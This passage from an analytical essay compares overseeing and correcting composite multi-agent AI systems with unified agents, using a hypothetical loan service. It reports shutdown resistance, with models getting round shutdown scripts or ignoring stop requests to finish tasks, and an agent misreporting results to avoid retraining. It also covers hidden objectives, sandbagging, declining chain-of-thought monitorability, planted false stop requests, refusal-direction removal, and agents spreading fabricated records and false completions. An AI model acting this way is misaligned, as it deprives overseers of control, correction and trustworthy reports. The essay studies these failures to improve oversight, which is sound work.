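This argument confuses whether a system has an objective with where that objective is. One component of the loan service might have the objective. For example, the supplier of the credit-scoring agent may have trained the agent on the decisions of a lender that favoured costly loans. The objective might also exist only in the prompts, routing rules and reward signals that connect the components. An orchestrator with the instruction "sell the most profitable loan the applicant will accept" could steer poor people into bad loans even if none of the four models had that objective itself. Or there might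 be no objective, and "steers the poor into bad loans" would be an observer's summary of the combined effects of several unrelated rules.

Inspecting the models can reveal only objectives that the models themselves have. If the objective is in the routing rules, the inspection will miss it, even though the service may pursue it as consistently as any unified agent would. The difficulty in that case comes from the composite structure. Incoherence is the cause only if the service has no objective anywhere.

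### Auditing one model for a hidden objective

Researchers test inspection methods with auditing games. They train a model to have an objective and conceal it, and auditors who don't know the objective try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model that secretly aimed at whatever its training rewarded. Three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed from their outputs alone.

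Human auditors can't repeat the same auditing game, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

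The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on the hardest.

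One ingenious success involved a model that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so the auditor rarely noticed anything odd in conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this lead and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it. A scoring model that favours one broker's clients could be equally hard to catch with ordinary applications, and the same method might expose it.

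A failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the credit-scoring agent has one at 10 per cent. If an audit would detect a hidden objective 58 per cent of the time but finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.5 per cent. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22 per cent. A failed search with that success rate would leave the chance at 8 per cent.

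Real objectives may be harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas an objective that emerges over the whole of training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help find implanted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Every model in these games also has something to find, which may not be true of the loan service. If the steering comes from its routing rules, the regulator could audit all four models, correctly find nothing in any of them, and still not know the cause.

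### When the goal is in the prompt

A model working on a task also has goals that it did not acquire in training. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such goals inside a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks to carry out in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then searched for the goals in the model's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text.

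In 122 of these heads, they found a signal that stood for the next task. They could turn the signal into a plain description of the task, which was right more than 90 per cent of the time just before the model began to write the code. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there.

However, the model kept going back to the prompt to compare the list of tasks with what it had already written, and did not seem to carry the goal forward as it worked. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used a wider set of 250 heads and replaced what those heads read in the task description with material from another prompt. The model then carried out the other prompt's task about 94 per cent of the time.

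This suggests that an inspector should read the orchestrator's messages before she examines the models that receive them. A scan of a model's weights between tasks would not show a goal that arrives with the next message. A scan during the task might show "find a loan this applicant will accept", but that could be the model's entire goal at that step, with no trace of steering.

The experiment used short coding tasks that the prompt spelled out, so it doesn't show that models never carry lasting goals. The same readout was much less reliable when the model had to work out a rule from examples, and described the rule correctly only 36 per cent of the time on average. Still, if a goal is in a prompt and someone kept that prompt, finding the goal may take no interpretability research.

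### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The regulator can also ignore the service's insides and ask what goal would best predict its decisions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. The investigator chooses which decisions to examine and which outcomes the system might care about. She works out how a system pursuing those outcomes would behave at each level of competence, assuming it is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than a uniform guess:

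score = average log-probability of the actual choices under the best goal-based prediction − their average log-probability under a uniform guess

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19, for pursuing cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

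MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss composites, but their definition doesn't require the decisions to come from one model, so the regulator can treat the whole service's choice of loan as the decision. Suppose half the applicants have low incomes and half have high ones. She first tests whether the service pursues interest income, which the costly loan always increases. A service that pursued only interest would have no reason to treat the two groups differently. Overall, 44.5 per cent of applicants get the costly loan, so the best prediction based on this goal is 44.5 per cent for everybody. The score is 0.006, which means that the service has almost no goal by this test.

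She then allows for a service whose goal depends on the loan and the applicant's income together. The best prediction is now 70 per cent for one group and 19 per cent for the other, and the score rises to 0.14. But the target now includes the service's own choice of loan, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions. She learns from the 0.14 only that the choice of loan depends on income, which she already knew from the complaints.

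She can learn more by changing the circumstances. If the lender withdraws the costly loan and the service begins adding fees to the cheaper one for low-income applicants, the service is pursuing the same goal by other means. If the gap disappears, it was probably a by-product. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to later work.

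The method also has practical limits: it requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, so past records alone are generally not enough, and it has been tested only on a grid of 40 squares. Mistaken beliefs can also be confused with goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that inaccuracies in a system's internal picture of the world limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals. If the credit-scoring agent wrongly predicts that low-income applicants would default on the cheaper loan, it may make the same decisions as an agent trying to sell the more expensive one.

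### How readable the agents' messages are

A composite may be easier to inspect than a single model in one respect, because its components exchange messages, plans and files that people can read. A single model doing all four jobs of the loan service could decide on a loan without writing down any of the steps. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued similarly that engineers can understand what a service does and control it even if the algorithm inside is opaque.

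This advantage depends on how reliable the text is. The most relevant evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions for relying on it. The model must need the written reasoning for difficult work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must also be able to use the text to catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could by watching the model's actions alone.

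Several of these conditions have weakened in the newest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra is also much better at controlling the content of its reasoning, which a model would probably need to do to hide its reasons deliberately. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. These are mostly the developers' own evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat, but the developers would have little reason to exaggerate a decline.

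Agents' reasoning in particular has become hard to read. When OpenAI published examples of reasoning by misbehaving sub-agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals. Davies and Bearman infer that readers would have struggled with the originals alone.

Messages between agents may remain clearer than private reasoning, because the receiving agent has to be able to use them. But a message that another agent can use may still be unclear to a person. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, mostly copies of one model, could follow one another's cryptic messages. Messages between the loan service's four suppliers are likely to be plainer, especially if they have to fit a fixed form. Reid and colleagues also suggest automatically rewording messages before delivery, which removes many but not all hidden signals.

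Readable text can also be false. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Anyone who opened the file would have seen that it was empty, but they would have needed a record of who created it, and from what, to learn that the list had never existed.

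Readable messages therefore help most when the objective is in the instructions that pass between components. They help less when the objective is inside a model, because the model can write a harmless message for a bad reason. If no part of the service has the objective, it will not appear in any message, even if every message is clear and honest.

### More decisions than people can review

Even if people can understand the text a composite produces, there may be too much for anyone to read. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. Reviewers who face a steady stream of plausible decisions start to trust them, approve them by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them, and this can happen without any visible failure.

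If two reviewers at the lender have 300 hours a month between them and a proper review takes ten minutes, they can review 1,800 of its 5,000 monthly applications. To cover all 5,000, they could spend an average of only 3.6 minutes on each. A small change in the system can greatly change how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. For the lender, that difference would be 480 applications a month.

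More time might not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, one with no outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. A loan that is lawful and affordable for a year but worse than the alternative has a similar silent defect.

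Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause some agents or add staff. They also recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible decisions, giving reviewers the authority to stop or undo what agents do, and keeping some decisions for people so that their skills don't fade. To test whether this works, the operator can slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

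That last measure is probably the most valuable, because it directly tests whether reviewers give any thought to what they approve. Sorting by risk could make the steering harder to find. Each costly loan is lawful and ordinary, so the lender would probably classify it as low-risk and let it through without review.

### Logs that no one reads together

The loan service's records are also scattered. The marketing supplier's log contains the offer, the credit-scoring supplier's log contains a probability of default, the compliance log contains a pass, and the orchestrator's log contains the loan that the service issued. Each log may be complete and easy to follow, but a reader couldn't tell from any one of them why this applicant got this loan. Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility.

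One proposal is to attach a short, readable record to every handoff, listing the sender, receiver, objective, task and relevant context. Agents should also log what they inferred from a message as well as what they received. If a credit-scoring agent reads a missing bank statement as a sign of poor finances, the log should show that assumption. A diagram of how information moves between the agents can help reviewers see where to look.

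Reid and colleagues would then test whether reviewers can use these records. The lender picks finished applications at random and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. It measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, which handoffs the reviewers miss and how confident they feel. Comparing confidence with accuracy would expose the false assurance reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for AI agents measure whether an agent reaches the right output and ignore whether a person could supervise it.

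Reconstructing cases one at a time would still not reveal the steering. A reviewer could find a sensible reason for every step in a low-income applicant's file, and would see the unfairness only by comparing many files.

### Records that would show the steering

In this example, the cause is several ordinary rules acting together. The marketing agent's supplier tuned it to increase completed applications. The costly loan has low payments in its first year, which attracts replies, so the agent leads with it in half of its offers to low-income applicants and a tenth of its offers to high-income ones. The orchestrator begins with whichever loan the offer mentioned. If that is the cheaper loan, the applicant has to send two years of accounts. On the first attempt, 40 per cent of low-income applicants and 10 per cent of high-income applicants leave the accounts out, though all of them have accounts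 to send. When the accounts are missing, the orchestrator moves on to the costly loan, which doesn't require them.

The credit-scoring agent estimates the chance of default within 12 months, and the costly loan's payments rise after that, so it raises no objection. The compliance agent finds nothing unlawful. The costly loan therefore goes to 70 per cent of low-income applicants (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 19 per cent of high-income applicants (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1).

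The service doesn't keep the most important record, which is whether the applicant also qualified for the cheaper loan, because the orchestrator stops at the first loan that passes. To find out, the lender has to sample past files, obtain any missing accounts and check each file against both loans. If it does this for 200 applicants in each group and the sample matches the true rates, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 43 to 59 percentage points, which is more than enough to establish that something is wrong.

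To find out why, the regulator needs one application number that links all four suppliers' logs, and a record of the order in which the orchestrator tried the loans and why it moved on from each. She also needs the prompts and routing rules in force that day, the measure the marketing agent's supplier used for tuning, and repayment records that continue past the first year. With these she can have the lender replay the sample offline, changing one rule at a time.

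| Rules used in the replay | Low-income applicants given the costly loan | High-income applicants given the costly loan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 70% | 19% | 51 points |
| Always try the cheaper loan first | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Ask again for missing accounts | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Both changes | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

One change alone removes 21 points of the gap and the other alone removes 11, but together they remove all 51. Repairing only one rule would leave most of the steering in place, so it makes little sense to ask which rule contains the objective. The regulator can explain and predict the result without finding an objective.

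If the service were instead a schemer with one hidden objective, it might recognise the replays and offer everyone the cheaper loan until the regulator left.

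## Correcting a system and shutting it down

Correcting a system takes four steps: noticing the fault, stopping the harm, changing whatever causes it, and making the change last. The lender has taken the first step, because it now knows why so many low-income applicants get the costly loan. It still has to suspend that loan, rewrite two rules, and check that the new rules survive the next update from a supplier.

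A correction can fail because the system resists it or because it doesn't reach every part of the system. An agent might resist by disabling its off-switch. A loan service whose agents all obey immediately may still send offers from a schedule that nobody cancelled. People who worry about unified agents mostly worry about resistance, but with composites the more likely problem is that a correction misses some part.

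Faults are not clearly easier to notice in one kind of system than in the other. An erratic system reveals its faults in tests, but a composite may make more decisions than its reviewers can read. A unified agent may have reason to hide its faults, but people learn more from each one they find. If staff catch the orchestrator splitting one large loan in two to get it past the compliance agent, they can guess that it will try similar tricks with other rules. By contrast, when the regulator traced the steering to a few ordinary rules, she learned nothing about what the service's other rules do together.

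An agent that benefits from going unnoticed also needs a different kind of monitoring. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends collecting records through a one-way channel, so that the agent never receives the monitor's findings and can't adjust to them. But the findings then don't correct the agent either, so people have to act on them.

### Why an agent with a stable goal may resist

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with a goal has reason to protect that goal, because it judges every possible future by the goal it has now. Suppose the orchestrator aims only for approvals, and forecasts 4,000 a month if nothing changes but 3,000 if the lender retrains it to aim for sound loans. Judged by its present goal, misreporting its results to prevent the retraining is worthwhile if doing so loses fewer than 1,000 approvals a month. Shutdown would lose all 4,000.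 This reasoning applies even if the agent doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes an agent without this resistance. Thorstad lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, and to correct any new agents it creates.

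Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem. If it expects to gain 100 units by continuing to run and the designers give it 90 for stopping, it will give up as many as 10 units to prevent shutdown. If they give it 110, it will try to get itself switched off. A reward of exactly 100 works only until the agent expects a different gain from continuing to run.

Thorstad doubts that the argument for resistance proves as much as people think. Staying in operation helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Turner and colleagues, which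 are often taken to show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what happens under most rearrangements of its values.

These are good objections to the claim that any agent with a goal will resist correction. They are less reassuring when the agent has the wrong goal, which is when correction matters most. An orchestrator whose only goal is to collect approvals would have a reason to resist a stop request, because stopping would lower its count.

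### An agent with no preference about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent can prefer more paperclips to fewer when both runs last an hour, but it has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. An agent prefers an option, in this sense, if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other.

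A missing preference differs from a tie, because a tie breaks as soon as one option improves. Thornley's example of a missing preference is someone who picks arbitrarily between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. The agent's missing preference has to persist however much one option improves, so even adding a million paperclips to the two-hour run must not make the agent prefer it.

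In practice an agent rarely picks how long it runs, but its actions make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour he gets won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks it. He calls an agent "neutral" if it never gives anything up to change the chances of different run lengths.

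In his worked example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting loses it one paperclip immediately but raises its chance of a second working step from 10 to 90 per cent.

| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
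| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each number of steps it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether it stops after one step or two. It ignores how its choice changes the chances of stopping at each step, so it allows shutdown, even though it has the same goal as the agent in the standard story of catastrophe.

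The argument works only if resisting shutdown has a downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resistance takes time, energy or computation that the agent could have used to make paperclips. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off-switch because that is the most convenient site. This agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, so putting several switches in different places should be enough to keep at least one usable.

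To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. They then tested language models in a new setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown came. According to the paper's online summary, training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less. The effect is large, but a model that pays to influence its shutdown 30 per cent of the time is still far from neutral.

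#### Can somebody exploit the missing preference?

Suppose an agent is due to have a one-hour run that makes five paperclips. A trader offers to swap this for a two-hour run, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers to swap the two-hour run for a one-hour run that makes four paperclips, and the agent may accept again. It would then have lost a paperclip and gained nothing, although it would never have swapped five paperclips for four directly.

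The worry is that a capable agent will anticipate this and fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes this as "Incomplete Preferences Want To Complete". Once the agent prefers some run lengths to others, it again has a reason to resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. In the example, it can refuse any run that is worse than one it has already given up, so it turns down the four-paperclip run. A designer needs only an agent that can do this, even if, as some philosophers think, it is irrational to let past choices matter in this way. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports the reply with theorems. It argues against John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had claimed that missing preferences lead agents into strategies that turn out worse than an available alternative no matter what happens.

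Sticking to a plan could also cause trouble, because an agent that has set out on a two-hour run might resist operators who want to stop it after one. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Every action leaves some chance of every length, and the neutral agent has complete preferences over choices of that kind, which tell it not to give anything up for a longer run. The trader cannot guarantee a two-hour run either. Thornley concedes that neutral agents are open to a different money pump, and that they may arrange in advance to resist shutdown if they later get good news. He expects such arrangements to take a lot of resources and to be fairly easy to spot.

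#### What neutrality costs

Neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can work for $1 or steal $2 for its user, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more whether it stops early ($2 rather than $1) or keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the operators can switch the agent off and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

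Thorstad objects that neutral agents sacrifice performance. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grid puzzles, pressing a button prolongs the game, which lets an agent collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins it gives up by not pressing. Cullen and colleagues report that their trained agents were 11 to 18 per cent more useful than ordinary ones in this kind of puzzle. But they measured usefulness against the best possible result for each length of game, so the score doesn't count coins lost by stopping early.

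The proposal deliberately gives up some coherence to make the agent easier to stop. Decision theorists usually count complete preferences as part of full coherence, and this agent's preferences have a gap. The gap is narrow, and the agent remains coherent about everything else. General incoherence wouldn't help in the same way, because an agent with erratic preferences about shutdown would resist some of the time.

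### What current models do when people tell them to stop

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to comply.

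*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5. It inserted stop requests into recordings of coding work, using six wordings at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

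Many of the models' stated reasons were about unfinished work. After being told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Stated reasons don't establish why a model did something, and on SWE-bench half of the failures came with no stated reason. Still, Omohundro's argument doesn't require a grand or lasting goal, because the goal of finishing the current task is reason enough to keep going for another minute.

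When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, whereas Fable 5 stopped for one. An agent that obeys every stop message can be halted by anyone who can write to the files it reads. Composites are more exposed to false stop requests because their components read one another's output.

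The small failure rates add up when many agents have to stop. If each of four agents independently ignores 3.6 per cent of requests to stop, all four stop only 86 per cent of the time. An operator can also cut off the programs that run the models without asking the agents, provided that it knows about all the programs.

### Stopping everything an agent has started

Suppose the lender switches off the orchestrator at noon. The marketing agent still has 600 offers scheduled for five o'clock. A sub-agent that the orchestrator started this morning keeps emailing applicants for their bank statements. A borrower's own agent is about to accept an offer made on Monday.

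Lu describes a way to handle this in test environments that suits a loan service equally well. The operator keeps a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, in a place where the agents can't edit it. To stop an agent, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw permissions. A program may be set to start work when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running or able to restart. The verifier can be simple, because checking whether a program is running is much easier than understanding what a capable agent was trying to do.

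Lu admits that the method depends on the quality of the record. If the record has gaps, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well. Shutdown also can't undo what has happened outside the system, such as a loan the lender has paid out. The lender can cancel the 600 offers and the emails, but it can only ask the borrower to stop his agent.

A single agent with access to tools can also leave work running, so this difficulty comes from delegation, not incoherence. A unified agent might leave work running on purpose. Thornley considers an agent that creates others to work for it, and argues that the easiest way to do this is to copy itself, so the copies will be neutral too. This argument doesn't apply to a mixed composite, because if the orchestrator passes work to another supplier's agent, the orchestrator's training doesn't make that agent willing to stop.

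One advantage of composites is that an operator can stop one part and keep the rest running. People are more willing to stop something on weak evidence when doing so causes little disruption. The lender can suspend the costly loan today and still process applications for the cheaper one. If a single model did all four jobs, the lender could still withdraw a loan product, but if it distrusted the model itself, it would have to close the service.

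### Changing one model

If one trait causes many faults, correcting that trait should fix them all. This is the great attraction of having a single target, and research on the internal activity of language models gives it some support. At each step of its work, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond to a particular direction in that space. To suppress such a trait, researchers remove the part of the arrow that points along it:

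new activity = h − (h · d) d

where h is the original activity and d is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the trait's direction is (1, 0), the new activity is (0, 4).

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They extracted a direction from one such model and used it to suppress the bad behaviour in versions trained on different harmful data. So faults on many subjects had a shared cause that researchers could find and remove. But as with the implanted objectives in AuditBench, the researchers had produced the misalignment themselves, here through narrow training, and a natural trait may be harder to isolate.

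The same technique can also do harm, because a trait that developers can easily correct may be just as easy for others to corrupt. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations governs whether it refuses harmful requests, and that removing this direction makes the model comply with them.

Retraining is the more common remedy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways of retraining small models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, each of which got about half an hour of training on one chip. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on several tests. Closing 90 per cent of the gap to a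 perfect score on one test and 10 per cent on another gave a score of 30 per cent, and making no progress on even one of the tests gave a score of zero.

For each of the ten failures, models treated with the top method beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data to correct all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in simulated audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

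These results are impressive, but most of them came from repairing ten faults separately. Repairs can also conflict. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant details change. It reduces sycophancy, but it can also entrench the model's existing bad tendencies. In the trial on Opus 4.8, they therefore rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, though this protects only against failures that are measured.

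*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents detect. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by choosing failures with established tests. A lender whose service has an unfamiliar fault would first have to build a test for it.

### Changing one part of a composite

A composite usually has no overall goal to defend, and its owner can replace a bad component without retraining anything. Switching to a newer model can help a great deal. Moving from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between teams and single agents in two of three settings.

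Fixing one component can make the whole composite worse, because the other components have often adapted to its fault. Suppose a lender wants to refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 10 per cent. Its credit-scoring agent has always overestimated that chance by 3 percentage points, so somebody long ago set the orchestrator's cut-off at 13 per cent. The lender then installs an accurate credit-scoring agent. The new agent passes every test, but the service begins to approve applicants whose chance of default is as high as 13 per cent. It will continue to do so until someone realises that the cut-off was set to compensate for the old agent's error.

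The lender can guard against this by replaying old applications through the whole service after every replacement, as the regulator did to find the cause of the steering. Developers have to retest a single model too, because it can lose one skill when it gains another. But one developer usually controls all of a model's training, whereas the lender's four suppliers may each update an agent without knowing what the others have adapted to.

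### Making the change last

In a single model, later training or unusual situations may bring a repaired fault back. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. A scheming model may also have learned only to act as though the repair worked. A developer can at least keep the repaired version and go back to it.

A composite stores information in many places, and a correction has to reach all of them. In AI Village, agents spent four days looking for the invented contact list despite repeated corrections. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how each agent there has its own virtual computer and memory files, and how the agents also exchange emails and documents. Telling them in the chat that the list isn't real doesn't delete the empty file that seemed to prove it was, or rewrite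 any agent's notes.

None of the agents needed a motive to hold on to the error. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post by AI Village's organisers, reports that they ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They saw many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its written reasoning before doing so. This suggests that a false belief can survive in a group of agents without any of them defending it, though it doesn't prove that the falsehoods were unintentional.

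Suppose a false claim sits in four agents' memory files, a shared folder and the chat history, and that a human correction has an independent 90 per cent chance of clearing each one. The chance that it clears all six is 53 per cent (0.9^6). If any copy remains, the other agents may pick the claim up again from it. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where responders wiped the agents' first message board and the agents had another within days.

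Agents that try to correct one another can add new errors. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes another day in AI Village, when Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had replied to a reader's comment on a blog. Claude Sonnet searched for the comment on its own blog, but the comment was on Opus's. When Sonnet didn't find it, it announced that it had discovered a fourth "false completion". Other agents would have replaced a true record with a false one if they had trusted the announcement.

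A lasting correction therefore has to include the records. The lender should mark the false entry as withdrawn and give the reason, so that an agent that finds an old copy can check it against the record. It should also find and correct anything other agents inferred from the entry. Lu recommends reviewing any stored information before restarting a system that will reuse it. Few operators will do this every time, because the stored information lets the agents resume where they left off.

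### Resistance and repeated attempts

An incoherent composite is more likely to accept correction, because it has no overall goal that the correction would threaten. Some of its components may still resist, as the models did to finish their tasks. Making the correction is easier in a unified agent, provided that the agent allows it and people can find the trait responsible. Composites are easier to stop in part, but harder to stop completely and to keep corrected.

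Operators can usually try again, which favours the composite. If each round of correction clears each of the six places 90 per cent of the time, a second round raises the chance of clearing all six from 53 to 94 per cent, and a third raises it to over 99 per cent. This works only if the operator knows about all six places and no copy spreads back between rounds. A unified agent that resists may learn from the first attempt and make the second one harder. If it resists well enough, there may be no second attempt. Successfully training a unified agent to allow shutdown removes that danger. The unified agent is then probably easier to correct than the composite, since the operator has one model to change and far fewer places to check.

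## Responsibility when many parts and people contributed

Rewriting the loan service's rules doesn't settle who should answer for the costly loans the lender has already made. Suppose a café owner qualified for the cheaper loan but got one of these, and now can't meet her payments. She might ask what caused her to get this loan, whether anybody deserves blame, who owes her an explanation, and who owes her money. These questions can have different answers.

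Causing something is the weakest of these relations. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example about a bus passenger who doesn't take the empty seat between two strangers. The strangers start talking and later marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody would call her to account for it.

Blame usually requires control and knowledge as well. A person had control if she could have acted differently in a way that mattered, and she had knowledge if she knew, or should have known, what her action might lead to. A courier who delivers a forged contract causes harm, but she doesn't deserve blame if she had no reason to suspect the forgery.

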